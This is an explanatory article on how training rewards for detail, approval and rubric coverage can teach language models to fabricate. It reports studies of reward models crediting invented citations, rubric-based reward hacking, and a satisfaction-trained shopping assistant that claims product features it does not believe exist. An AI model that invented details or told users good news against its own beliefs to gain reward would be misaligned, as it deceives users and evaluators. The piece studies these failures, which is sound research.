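# How rewarding distinctiveness or specificity pushes language models toward fabrication

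## What does it mean to reward specificity, and how could that teach fabrication?

A language model that is unsure when a bridge opened can write "1887", "the 1880s" or "I don't know". The exact year is the most useful answer if it is right, but it is also the most likely to be wrong. Which answer the model learns to write depends on how each is scored in training. If the scorer favors exact years and seldom checks them, "1887" will tend to score highest whether or not it is correct, and the model may learn to supply years it has no basis for.

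Developers have used many training signals that reward specificity in some way. Sometimes the preference is explicit. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) points to earlier work on chatbots and on factual question answering that instructed annotators to favour the more specific response. In other cases the preference is indirect, because a caption that fits only one picture, or an argument full of figures, scores better on whatever the developers measure. A score that rewards detail without checking it could plausibly teach a model to make detail up. But a more detailed model can be less accurate for several different reasons, and distinguishing them requires some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

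### Specific, distinctive, grounded, fabricated

A statement is more specific the more possibilities it rules out. For example, "1887" rules out nine years that "the 1880s" leaves open. Researchers in this area mostly use "informativeness" to mean specificity measured on a numerical scale, although in ordinary speech the word also covers whether the listener wanted to know.

A description is distinctive if it lets a listener pick out its target from other candidates, so "the stone bridge" is distinctive among steel bridges but not among other stone bridges. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) presents this as a game in which a speaker describes a target and a listener has to find it among distractors. If the distractors differ from the target in only one detail, the speaker has to include that detail. The listener can still find the target when part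 of the description is false. For example, if the only stone bridge among the candidates opened in 1883, "the stone bridge of 1887" is still enough to identify it.

Grounding is the support of a claim by an identifiable source, such as a document, an image or a retrieved page. A fabrication is a specific claim, presented as fact, that neither the source nor the world supports. The term does not imply lying, since it applies whether or not the model represents the claim as false. Most of the literature uses the looser term "hallucination". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use it for plausible falsehoods, and they note that it is also commonly defined as output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. Output can be ungrounded without being false, as when a summary adds a true fact that is missing from the document.

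### Why detail costs probability

Adding a detail to a statement never raises its chance of being true and nearly always lowers it. For example, "the bridge opened in 1887" can't be more probable than "the bridge opened in the 1880s", because the second is true whenever the first is. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this the extension rule: if A covers every possibility that B covers, then P(A) ≥ P(B). This literature uses "backing off" to mean replacing a claim with a vaguer one that is more likely to be true. Goren and colleagues give an example of a failure to back off. In February 2023 Google's chatbot Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The claim would have been true without "very first", but the first such pictures had been taken nearly two decades earlier, and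 Alphabet lost roughly $100 billion in market value after the error.

The standard measure of informativeness makes the trade explicit. Write μ(s) for the share of cases in which a statement s would be true. Then

I(s) = −log μ(s).

Suppose the cases are the 12,352,844 people whom Goren and colleagues counted in the database Wikidata, of whom 135,340 were born in England and 20,313 in London. With base-2 logarithms, "born in England" carries about 6.5 bits and "born in London" about 9.2. Goren and colleagues instead use a normalised variant that runs from 0 to 1, on which the two claims score 0.28 and 0.39. Denamganaï uses the minus-log form for descriptions of a model's internal states, and *Core* (2024), a method for scoring the factual precision of text, weights claims by minus the log of a conditional probability.

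If s entails t, then μ(s) cannot exceed μ(t), so s is at least as informative as t and no more probable. But μ is a share of cases in general, while the model's chance of being right is about this particular bridge. A model whose training text included a dozen accounts of the opening ceremony can write "1887" and be both informative and likely to be right, whereas a model that knows too little about the bridge has to trade one for the other.

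The measure does not depend on whether a statement is true. The philosophers Bar-Hillel and Carnap, who proposed a version of it in 1952, accepted that a false sentence with a lot of content counts as highly informative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) uses a forecast given to a caterer as an example. If exactly 200 guests will come, "201 people will attend" is false and "between 100 and 200 will attend" is true, yet the false forecast is more informative on any natural understanding of the word. On this scale a contradiction, which is true in no possible case, has infinite information. Rewarding truth alone fails differently, because a speaker can earn the reward with statements that convey almost nothing. As Denamganaï observes, whatever a true statement entails is also true, including statements as empty as "the model is processing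 text".

By convention, speakers who know only part of an answer give that part. In the 1975 essay *Logic and Conversation*, Grice imagines someone planning a trip through France who asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France". The answer is less informative than the traveller needs. Grice explains that a cooperative speaker should both give as much information as the occasion requires and assert nothing without adequate evidence, and here the speaker can't do both. The speaker therefore gives less information, and the listener correctly infers that the speaker doesn't know the town.

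### How a score changes a model

A reward model scores responses in place of a human judge. Developers show raters two responses to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train a network to give each response a score r so that the predicted chance of a rater preferring A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores 0.6 higher than B, the model predicts that raters will prefer A about 65% of the time. Factual accuracy affects the scores only through the raters' choices. If they prefer "1887" to "the 1880s" without looking it up, the network learns to score exact years higher. The score is therefore a proxy reward, a measurable substitute for what the designers want.

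Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such a score to change the language model. Training usually starts with a model that can already continue text and follow instructions. The model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this kind of preference training as more complex than instruction tuning, partly because it often relies on proxies for the true objective and on noisier data.

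Best-of-n selection is simpler and doesn't change the model's weights. The model writes n answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This can't teach the model to fabricate, but it can make users see fabricated answers more often. Suppose a model invents a year in one answer out of ten and never gives the right year, and the reward model always prefers an answer with a year in it. With n = 16, the chance that at least one answer contains an invented year is 1 − 0.9^16, so the user sees an invented year about 81% of the time. Developers can also train the model on the winning answers, which does change the weights and makes the model itself more likely to invent a year.

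Policy-gradient methods are the usual way of doing the adjusting in RLHF. The "policy" π is the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses. For a prompt x the model writes a response y, which earns a reward R, and the algorithm moves the weights in the direction

(R − R̄) × ∇ log π(y | x),

where R̄ is a baseline such as the average reward and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes y more probable. Answers that beat the baseline become more likely and the rest become less so. As the Manning edition of Lambert's book explains, the algorithm works on text written by the current version of the model, often over thousands or millions of batches with updates in between. In the basic version the reward attaches to the whole response, so a false year inside an otherwise excellent answer gets more probable along with everything around it. And the same weights serve every prompt.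 What grows is probably not so much the belief that this one bridge opened in 1887 as a general tendency to give a year wherever a year would look good.

### When an invented detail pays

Suppose that including a detail adds a bonus b to the reward. The detail is true with probability p. If it is false, the scorer catches the error with probability d and takes off a penalty c. Including the detail then changes the expected reward by b − (1 − p) × d × c, so it pays whenever

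b > (1 − p) × d × c.

Suppose the year of the bridge earns a bonus of b = 0.6 and has a probability p = 0.3 of being right, and the penalty for a caught error is c = 2. If the scorer catches one error in five (d = 0.2), the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.28. That is less than the bonus, so writing "1887" earns more reward on average than leaving the year out, even though it is wrong seven times in ten. At d = 0.9 the expected penalty is 1.26, and leaving the year out is better. The break-even point is d = 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43. The model does not have to calculate any of this, because policy-gradient training averages over many prompts and so favors the choice with the higher expected reward.

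The weak spot is d, and there is some reason to expect it to be low for this kind of detail. Tversky and Kahneman gave people a sketch of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a history of activism, and asked how probable various statements about her were. People tended to rank "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above plain "bank teller", although a conjunction can't be more probable than one of its parts. Across this problem and a similar one, the more detailed statement ranked higher in all twelve comparisons, among both statistically naive undergraduates and doctoral students in decision science. A rater judging by intuition may therefore find an answer more credible because of the details that make it less likely to be true.

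People also respond to incentives for precision. *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Ackerman and Goldsmith, 2008) describes an earlier experiment in which participants answered factual questions at two levels of precision, such as a three-year and a ten-year interval for Boris Becker's last Wimbledon title, and then chose which answer to submit for money. When precision paid relatively more, they submitted more of the precise answers and accepted lower confidence in them. Ackerman and Goldsmith's own experiments let participants answer as vaguely as they liked. Those who knew little still often gave answers that didn't meet their own standard of confidence, apparently because a range wide enough to meet it would have sounded absurd. They could avoid this by answering "don't know" when that option was offered.

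The inequality contains an idealisation. It gives true and false details the same bonus, which is what people mean when they call a reward "orthogonal to truth". Real rewards are seldom quite like that. Raters recognise some true details, and true details tend to fit the rest of an answer better. With separate bonuses b_T for a true detail and b_F for a false one, the condition becomes

p × b_T + (1 − p) × b_F > (1 − p) × d × c.

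If only true details earn the 0.6, the left side falls to 0.18, and at d = 0.2 adding the year no longer raises the expected reward. But a reward can track truth quite well and still encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". In these tests b_F and c are both zero, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, unless the test deducts points for errors. Their example of the resulting bluff is "September 30" in place of "Sometime in autumn". The lack of a penalty doesn't fully explain that choice, since the vaguer answer is more likely to be right. The grader must also give the vaguer answer no credit, and Goren and colleagues cite earlier work finding that standard question-answering tests do accept only one level of detail.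 How far a given reward departs from the ideal case has to be determined empirically in each setting.

### Three routes to more falsehood

Suppose a model's answers contain ten claims, one of them false, and that after training with a reward for detail they contain more false claims. This could happen in at least three ways.

A model rewarded for specificity may make more false claims only because it makes more claims. If it goes from ten claims to twenty and 10% are still false, the number of false claims rises from one to two. Factual precision, the share of claims that have support, stays at 90%, so the model is no more likely to fabricate any given claim.

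Or the extra claims may come from what the model knows least well. A model that states its surest facts first has only less certain ones left when it is rewarded for adding ten more. If one of the first ten claims is false and three of the next ten are, precision drops from 90% to 80%. *Factuality on Demand* (2026), which trains models to meet a chosen level of factual accuracy, describes how a model given more freedom adds details that are less verifiable or more speculative, and mentions more facts with some loss of accuracy.

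The third possibility is that false details themselves earn reward, even if the answer gets no longer. If the model replaces four of its ten safe claims with specific details that are true 30% of the time, and the other six keep the old error rate, it makes 3.4 errors on average and precision is 66%. The reward has then taught the model to fabricate. By the inequality, a detail known to be false (p = 0) raises the expected reward only if b > d × c, which means d below 0.3 with the numbers above. At d = 0.4, giving a year with a 30% chance of being right still slightly raises the expected reward, because the bonus is 0.6 and the expected penalty is 0.56. But this happens only because the true years make up for the false ones, which lose 0.2 each on average. At d = 0.2, even a false year gains 0.2 on average, so the model can gain reward by giving a year without knowing anything about the bridge.

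Counting false claims before and after training can't distinguish between these routes. If precision falls even when the number of claims is held fixed, the model isn't making more false claims merely because it is making more claims. Finding that false details score higher than leaving them out would be stronger evidence that the reward teaches fabrication, as would finding that the model now gives specifics where it used to withhold them.

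The comparison with the model before reward training matters because models lean towards specificity without any reward. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, tested the Pythia models, which learned only from The Pile, a large text collection. They took sentences such as "Allan Peiper was born in", replaced the real names with made-up ones, and compared how readily the models would continue with a wrong but specific place or with a safe phrase such as "his hometown". The smaller models favoured the safe phrase, while the larger ones favoured the specific place. Srinivas and colleagues suggest this is because online text is written to inform and so is usually specific. Kalai and colleagues give a statistical reason to expect errors before reward training: if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about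 a fifth of birthdays wrong. An invented year from a reward-trained model is therefore weak evidence that the reward caused the invention, unless we know how often the same model invented years before reward training.

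## Do human raters and reward models pay for detail that may be false?

Rewarding detail teaches a model to fabricate only if graders give credit for false details and seldom notice that they are false. Researchers can measure both without training a model, by showing graders answers that differ in a known way and comparing the scores. The graders may be people, reward models, or general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges, and they don't all make the same mistakes.

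### What human raters miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how the tone of an answer affects the errors that people see in it. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative in some cases, and cautious and uncertain in others. Crowdworkers marked each answer for factual errors, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Hosking and colleagues then checked a subset carefully themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of answers with a factual error were:

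| Instruction to the model | Errors according to crowdworkers | Errors according to Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the reverse of the correct order. Even if every error they marked was real, they caught only about 21% of the errors in ordinary answers and 9% in assertive ones, compared with 57% in cautious ones. In the earlier bridge example, guessing the year was worthwhile as long as the scorer caught fewer than 43% of errors. The comparison is rough because these rates are per answer, not per detail, but it suggests that ordinary raters' detection rates can easily fall below such a threshold.

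Errors that raters do notice may not lower scores much either. In a separate experiment on 900 outputs, one group of crowdworkers marked errors and another gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The effect of factual errors may look small partly because the analysis used the crowdworkers' error marks, which probably missed most of the real errors. The marks also seem to reflect raters' general impression of quality. When Hosking and colleagues paired answers with the wrong questions, people marked the answers as less factual, even though the mismatch doesn't make a statement false.

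This experiment doesn't fully separate assertiveness from specificity, because the cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims. Technical vocabulary had no significant effect on how many factual errors people saw. Tversky and Kahneman's Linda experiment is clearer evidence that detail itself adds credibility, because its two statements differ only in one detail. But that detail fit the description of Linda, and a less fitting detail might not have had the same effect.

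Citations are details that readers could check. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' votes between answers from language models with web search, and sorted the citations by whether the source supported the claim. Supporting citations made users more likely to choose an answer (a coefficient of 0.29), and irrelevant ones had almost the same effect (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Some of the irrelevant citations came with invented connections between claim and source, so these users were rewarding a form of fabrication.

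Users of SciArena, a platform for comparing answers about scientific literature, were more discerning. According to *SciArena* (2025), they preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) estimated the effects of citation count, answer length and several other features on votes from the same platform. An answer with one standard deviation more citations won 3.6 percentage points less often among human voters, and length made no significant difference. When a Llama model judged SciArena answers, one standard deviation of extra length raised the win rate by 10 percentage points. How readily people trust detail therefore seems to depend a good deal on who they are and what they are judging, and replacing them with a model can introduce a bias they didn't have.

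### Length and detail in reward models

Early work found that much of what reward models rewarded was length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with RLHF on three sets of preferences: human judgements of long answers (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack) and automatically generated preferences between conversational replies (RLCD). They sorted answers into narrow length bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the maximum length. Few WebGPT answers from before and after training were similar in length, so they repeated the comparison after training with a stronger penalty for departing from the starting model. Still, only 15% of the gain remained.

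Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only length. A simulated panel of raters preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. On RLCD the length formula did slightly better, at 64% against 63%. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model worked less well, so the training must have changed more than the word count. They suggest that the penalty for departing from the starting model discouraged repetitive padding, and that the model may have had to become more descriptive to fill the space. If so, a reward for length is partly an unintentional reward for detail.

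In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured whether added detail was true for Llama-2 70B. They trained the model on human-written answers, then had it grade its own answers for how well they followed instructions. Next they trained it to favour the kind of answer it had graded highly, using direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The new model beat the old one in 73% of comparisons on a test of instruction-following. It also wrote longer biographies, which averaged 24.6 correct claims and 35.0 false ones, up from 21.1 and 26.8. Factual precision fell from 44.7% to 42.3%.

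If the old claims stayed the same, the training added 11.7 claims per biography, and only about 30% of them were true, well below the model's earlier precision. This is consistent with a model that has run out of facts it knows well. The pattern doesn't seem to be general, though. On a second set of factual questions, precision rose from 38.6% to 41.6%. On a third, average precision fell from 54.4% to 52.9%, although the answers gained an average of 6.9 correct claims and only one false claim. A model probably runs out of knowledge faster when writing biographies of little-known people than when answering a question about the history of coffee.

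These results are from 2023 and 2024, and reward models have improved since. But *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) altered answers to introduce known biases and found that even strong reward models, such as a Llama-based version of Skywork-Reward-V2, were still highly susceptible to several of them, as was Claude 3.7 Sonnet acting as a judge.

### Evidence that reward models favour vagueness

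*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often prefer a vague answer to a specific one. GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions, mostly about language-processing research, to make them vaguer while trying to keep everything else the same. Three people then judged each pair. Four reward models, all trained on a popular collection of preference data, chose the vague version far more often than people did. They disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs, which is worse than chance. Commercial models acting as judges also favoured vagueness more than people did.

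This is evidence against reward models favouring exact dates and figures as such. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest one reason is that vague statements are harder to prove wrong, so raters may penalise them less in the training data. A model trained on such a reward might then be more inclined to avoid fabrication by being vague, for example by writing "the 1880s" instead of "1887".

But the vague answers in this experiment also made more claims, because Bharadwaj and colleagues define the bias as favouring many non-specific claims over a few specific ones. Their sample specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes. The vague version mentions weight, body composition, health and well-being in a single sentence. A reward model that favoured broad coverage would choose the vague version even if it did not favour vagueness. In their test of length,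 the sample "longer" answer is also more specific. It adds that the exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day and that it reduces cortisol, neither of which is in the original, so a preference for that answer could be a preference for specifics.

These studies therefore don't separate the effects of length, assertiveness and specificity. Hosking and colleagues varied tone, and the amount of detail changed with it. Singhal and colleagues compared answers of equal length but didn't measure how specific they were. None of the studies ran the decisive experiment, which would hold length, tone and the number of claims fixed, and compare a true year, a false year and a correct decade in the same sentence. Most plausibly, reward models of this period rewarded coverage, meaning more points and more topics, and rewarded exactness mainly when it came with coverage. A language model can earn that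 kind of reward by making more claims, without making any single claim more precise.

The reward models' bias toward vague answers is fairly easy to reduce. Bharadwaj and colleagues made vague rewrites of answers that raters had rejected, labelled the rewrites as the worse answers, and trained the reward models further. The models' disagreement with people over vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points, and their scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. But if the bias was discouraging fabrication, removing it without adding a check on truth could increase the reward for fabrication.

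### Model judges and invented references

Language models acting as judges are easy to test for credulity because researchers can edit an answer and ask for a second verdict. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) used GPT-4 to insert a fake citation into an answer, and counted any change of verdict as a sign of bias. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses a harder test, in which the citation supports a false claim. For example, one answer correctly states that nothing in particular happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%, while the other cites a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." for the claim that the phone dies. A judge that chooses the second answer rewards the kind of detail that a model could learn to invent.

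It is less clear that a model could exploit this weakness just by adding more references. Earlier studies had found that judges treat references as a sign of quality whether or not they are relevant, and *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) tested whether adding them would inflate a model's scores. The first attempt added genuine references on the general topic of each question. The second added five to seven references chosen to match what GPT-4 would have answered. Neither worked on GPT-4o-mini, whose explanations often gave "unnecessary" references as a reason for a lower score. Because the references were genuine and were marked down for their relevance, the experiment doesn't show that judges would catch an invented study cited for a particular claim.

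Judges do much better when their only task is to check references. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a language-model judge built for this purpose and tested against human labels. The judge caught 78% of 73 fabricated citations, and its typical mistake was to call a real citation fake. In the bridge example, a detection rate of 78% would be enough to stop guessing from raising the expected reward. Models may therefore miss fabrications in ordinary grading mainly because nobody has asked them to look, rather than because they can't recognise them.

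### Checklists that reward content

Many developers now grade open-ended answers with rubrics, which are checklists written for each question. A judge model decides which items the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of items met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified 12,956 items from medical and science rubrics and found that the rubrics were overwhelmingly lists of things to include. Items requiring a specific assertion, such as that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, carried 49.4% of the weight. Items requiring the judge to check the answer for errors carried 3.6%.

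A rubric like this rewards only the specific claims on its list, so an invented claim should get no credit. But an invented claim also carries almost no penalty, so a model can raise its score by including everything that might be on the list. A careless judge raises the score further by crediting claims that don't really match. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, they checked each newly credited item against three stronger models. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. In about a fifth of all the mistaken credits, the judge had checked only that the answer was on the right topic.

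Using a better judge didn't solve the problem. In the medical run with that judge, three frontier models compared answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The answers became nearly three times as long after training. The three models' average rating for completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63 out of 7, while factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness fell from 5.71 to 2.80.

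The claim counts suggest that the model made more false claims mainly because it made more claims, rather than because the rubric taught it to fabricate. As the model satisfied more of the items that reward content, its answers to the same question contained more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The error rate was almost uncorrelated with rubric satisfaction (−0.01), and the same holds for the specific-assertion items alone. The fall in factual correctness is compatible with this because the rating scale counted errors. One or two minor errors earned a 5 and three or four earned a 3, so a longer answer with the same error rate would score lower. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational and that they ran each configuration only once.

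Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment in which researchers plant a known bias in the judge and watch when the model begins to exploit it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead uses a warning sign during training, the share of items that the training judge accepts but a stronger judge rejects. Other graders now get explicit instructions about invented detail, such as the principle in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) that any answer with a hallucinated detail is automatically inferior to one without such flaws, however long or polished it is.

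### Imitation as a rival explanation

Models may also invent details without any reward for detail. Before preference training, developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers, often written by people or by stronger models. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models learn to invent details from examples that contain facts they don't know. A model can't easily learn the right birth year for an obscure person, but it can learn that answers about obscure people contain birth years. When it is later asked about another unfamiliar person, it produces a plausible year.

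Researchers fine-tuned three versions of Llama-2 7B on trivia questions. The first was trained on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that reply more often as new questions became less familiar. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned to questions at random, and its use of the phrase didn't depend on how familiar a question was. The models' responses to unfamiliar questions depended on the kind of answer paired with unfamiliar questions in training, rather than on how often "I don't know" appeared.

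The results in *FLAME* let us compare this effect with the effect of preference training. Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of the model on its own answers to factual questions, so that the examples contained little it didn't already know. For biographies, the results were:

| Training of Llama-2 70B | Factual precision | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with five sample biographies in the prompt | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 |
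| Fine-tuning on human-written answers | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| The same, then ordinary preference training | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Fine-tuning on its own answers to factual questions | 49.5% | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| The same, then ordinary preference training | 46.3% | 24.0 | 28.7 |
| The same, then preference training that also rewards accuracy | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 |

Learning from human-written answers lowered precision by 8.4 points, and ordinary preference training lowered it by another 2.4. Imitating human answers therefore looks like the larger cause here, although the sample biographies may have helped the untrained model. Preference training also contributed, since it lowered precision by 3.2 points in the model that had learned from its own answers.

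Preference training can teach a model to write as if it had looked things up, even when the training favours the more accurate answers. In a smaller trial with Llama-2 7B, Lin and colleagues used biographies written with the help of a search tool as the preferred answers and the model's unaided biographies as the rejected ones. The preferred answers had a precision of 55.4%, against 39.1% for the rejected ones, but a model trained on these pairs reached only 23.5% when tested without the search tool.

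The same difficulty affects reward models. Kang and colleagues trained one on GPT-3.5's biographies and plot summaries, using scores from an automatic fact-checker. It greatly overrated answers about subjects unfamiliar to it, because its training data had attached high scores to facts it couldn't verify. They trained a second reward model on answers from Llama-2 7B, the model it was built on. Those answers were mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects, and the second reward model didn't overrate answers about such subjects. Training with the first reward model produced biographies in which 53% of the facts were true, compared with 64% for the second. A reward model can therefore give high scores to false detail even when its training labels are accurate, because it lacks the knowledge to identify the detail as false.

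The reward still matters on its own. In another of Kang and colleagues' experiments, two models trained with reinforcement learning both received +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model that also lost 3 points for abstaining guessed on unfamiliar questions, while the one that lost nothing for abstaining increasingly declined to answer. *FLAME* accordingly changes both stages of training. The model learns from its own answers wherever a question calls for facts, and preference training includes extra pairs chosen for accuracy by a fact-checking reward. This raised precision on biographies from 42.3% with standard training to 47.9% without harming instruction-following, but precision was still below the 49.5% that the model had reached before any preference training.

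## Does training on human approval make models claim what they do not know?

People often rate an assistant's answer before they can find out whether it was right. A shopper who is wrongly told that a television has the feature they want may rate the assistant highly and discover the mistake only after buying. If developers train on that first rating, a false "yes" can earn the assistant more reward than an honest "I don't know".

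### A shopping assistant trained for satisfaction

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated online shop. A customer sees three products with their prices and asks which have a certain feature. The assistant has a list of each product's features, which the customer can't see. Liang and colleagues made three versions of this list by editing the cheapest product's entry for the requested feature. The product was listed as having the feature in one version and lacking it in another, and the third didn't specify. With 1,200 shopping scenarios, this gave 3,600 test cases.

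They compared two open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, before and after training for customer satisfaction. The trained models came from the group's earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Both papers call the training RLHF, although the customers in it were simulated. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and chose the better of two conversations without finding out how the purchase had turned out. For the test, another language model recorded whether each answer described the feature as present, absent or uncertain. The results for Llama-3-8B, before and after training, were:

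| Entry in the product list | Assistant said "present" | Assistant said "absent" | Assistant was uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 3.7% → 1.2% | 8.8% → 1.0% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 16.8% → 5.8% | 62.3% → 9.7% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 61.9% → 25.8% | 26.3% → 6.3% |

Llama-2-7B changed in much the same way. Its unsupported positive claims rose from 22.3% to 79.1% when the list didn't specify the feature, and from 18.8% to 70.9% when the product lacked it.

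In one example, a customer wants a microwave oven with a quick-start button, and the list doesn't specify whether the cheapest oven has one. Before training, the assistant pointed this out. After training, it told the customer that all three ovens had the button and recommended the cheapest.

The assistant's claims also became much less informative about the facts. The association between the list entries and the assistant's claims, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one), fell from 0.575 to 0.269. Some association remained, because the trained assistant was still more likely to say a feature was absent when it really was.

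This training seems to have rewarded good news rather than definite answers in general. If it had rewarded any definite answer, the assistant should also have said "absent" more often when the list didn't specify. Instead, those answers fell from 16.8% to 5.8%. The incentive is the same as in the bridge example, except that the customer has almost no chance of catching an error before giving the rating.

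### Feedback after the outcome is known

If late discovery is the cause, letting customers see the outcome before they give feedback should reduce the false claims. Liang and colleagues had tried this in the earlier paper, with a method they call hindsight simulation. The simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides whether to buy. A language model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the product meets the customer's requirement, and the customer sees it before choosing the better conversation. The assistant can still raise the customer's hopes by exaggerating, but it can't change the outcome the customer sees.

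They scored each purchase by its value to the customer. A product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable one. Llama-2-7B averaged −0.71 when trained on immediate feedback, so its customers would have been better off buying nothing. It averaged +0.18 when trained on hindsight feedback. The average was still +0.12 when Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, so the result didn't depend on using a larger model to simulate them.

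The simulated customers' approval proved a reasonable stand-in for that of real people. Liang and colleagues had 200 people shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
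| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked both assistants about equally until they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that the timing of the feedback caused much of the harm, since both assistants started from the same model and learned the same task. But value to the customer measures fabrication only indirectly, because an assistant can also cause a bad purchase by leaving out an important fact.

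Hindsight feedback also works only if the user notices the consequences of a falsehood. A customer soon discovers that a television lacks a feature, but someone who reads that a bridge opened in 1887 may never learn that the year was wrong. Delayed feedback on a claim like the bridge's date would probably require someone to check the facts.

How much harm training does also depends on how the model behaves beforehand. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies a related problem, in which models agree with users who are wrong. It proves that training makes this agreement more common when it is overrepresented among the high-reward answers the starting model already gives. The shopping assistant fits this pattern, because Llama-3-8B already claimed unsupported features in 12% to 21% of cases before training, so there were false claims to reinforce.

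### Losing a belief or ceasing to report it

Training could produce a false claim about a product in two ways. The model might stop representing what the list says accurately, or it might still represent the fact accurately but stop reporting it. In the second case, a developer may be able to recover the fact by asking differently or by reading the model's internal states.

Liang and colleagues argue that the second explanation fits better. Their term "bullshit" comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is indifferent to truth. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it, while a bullshitter doesn't. To measure this indifference, they ask the model directly whether a product has the feature and take the probability it gives to "yes" as its belief, p. They then compare this with what the assistant told the customer, y, which is 1 for a claim that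 the feature is present and 0 for a denial. The Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (m₁ − m₀)/s × √(q(1 − q)).

Here m₁ is the average belief for products that the assistant said had the feature, m₀ is the average belief for the other products, and q is the share of products in the first group. The beliefs have standard deviation s, and r is the ordinary correlation between beliefs and claims.

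Suppose the assistant's beliefs about four televisions are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. If it claims the feature for the first two only, then m₁ − m₀ = 0.8, s = 0.4 and q = 0.5. This gives r = 1 and an index of 0, so the claims follow the beliefs perfectly. If it also claims the feature for the third television, r falls to about 0.58 and the index rises to 0.42. If it instead claims the feature for one television at 0.9 and one at 0.1, the index is 1. An assistant that always says the opposite of what it believes has r = −1 and an index of 0, so a low index means honesty if r is positive and consistent lying if r is negative.

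After the satisfaction training, the index rose by 0.285. The assistant claimed features much more often, even those it rated as unlikely when asked directly. Liang and colleagues infer that it had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth rather than confused about it.

The inference is fairly convincing for products that lacked the feature, but weaker for those where the list didn't specify. The direct question allowed only "yes" or "no", so a model that detected the missing information could not report it, and a probability near 50% could mean several things. A better test would let the model answer "not specified". If it chose that answer when asked directly but told the customer "yes", its report would clearly differ from its belief.

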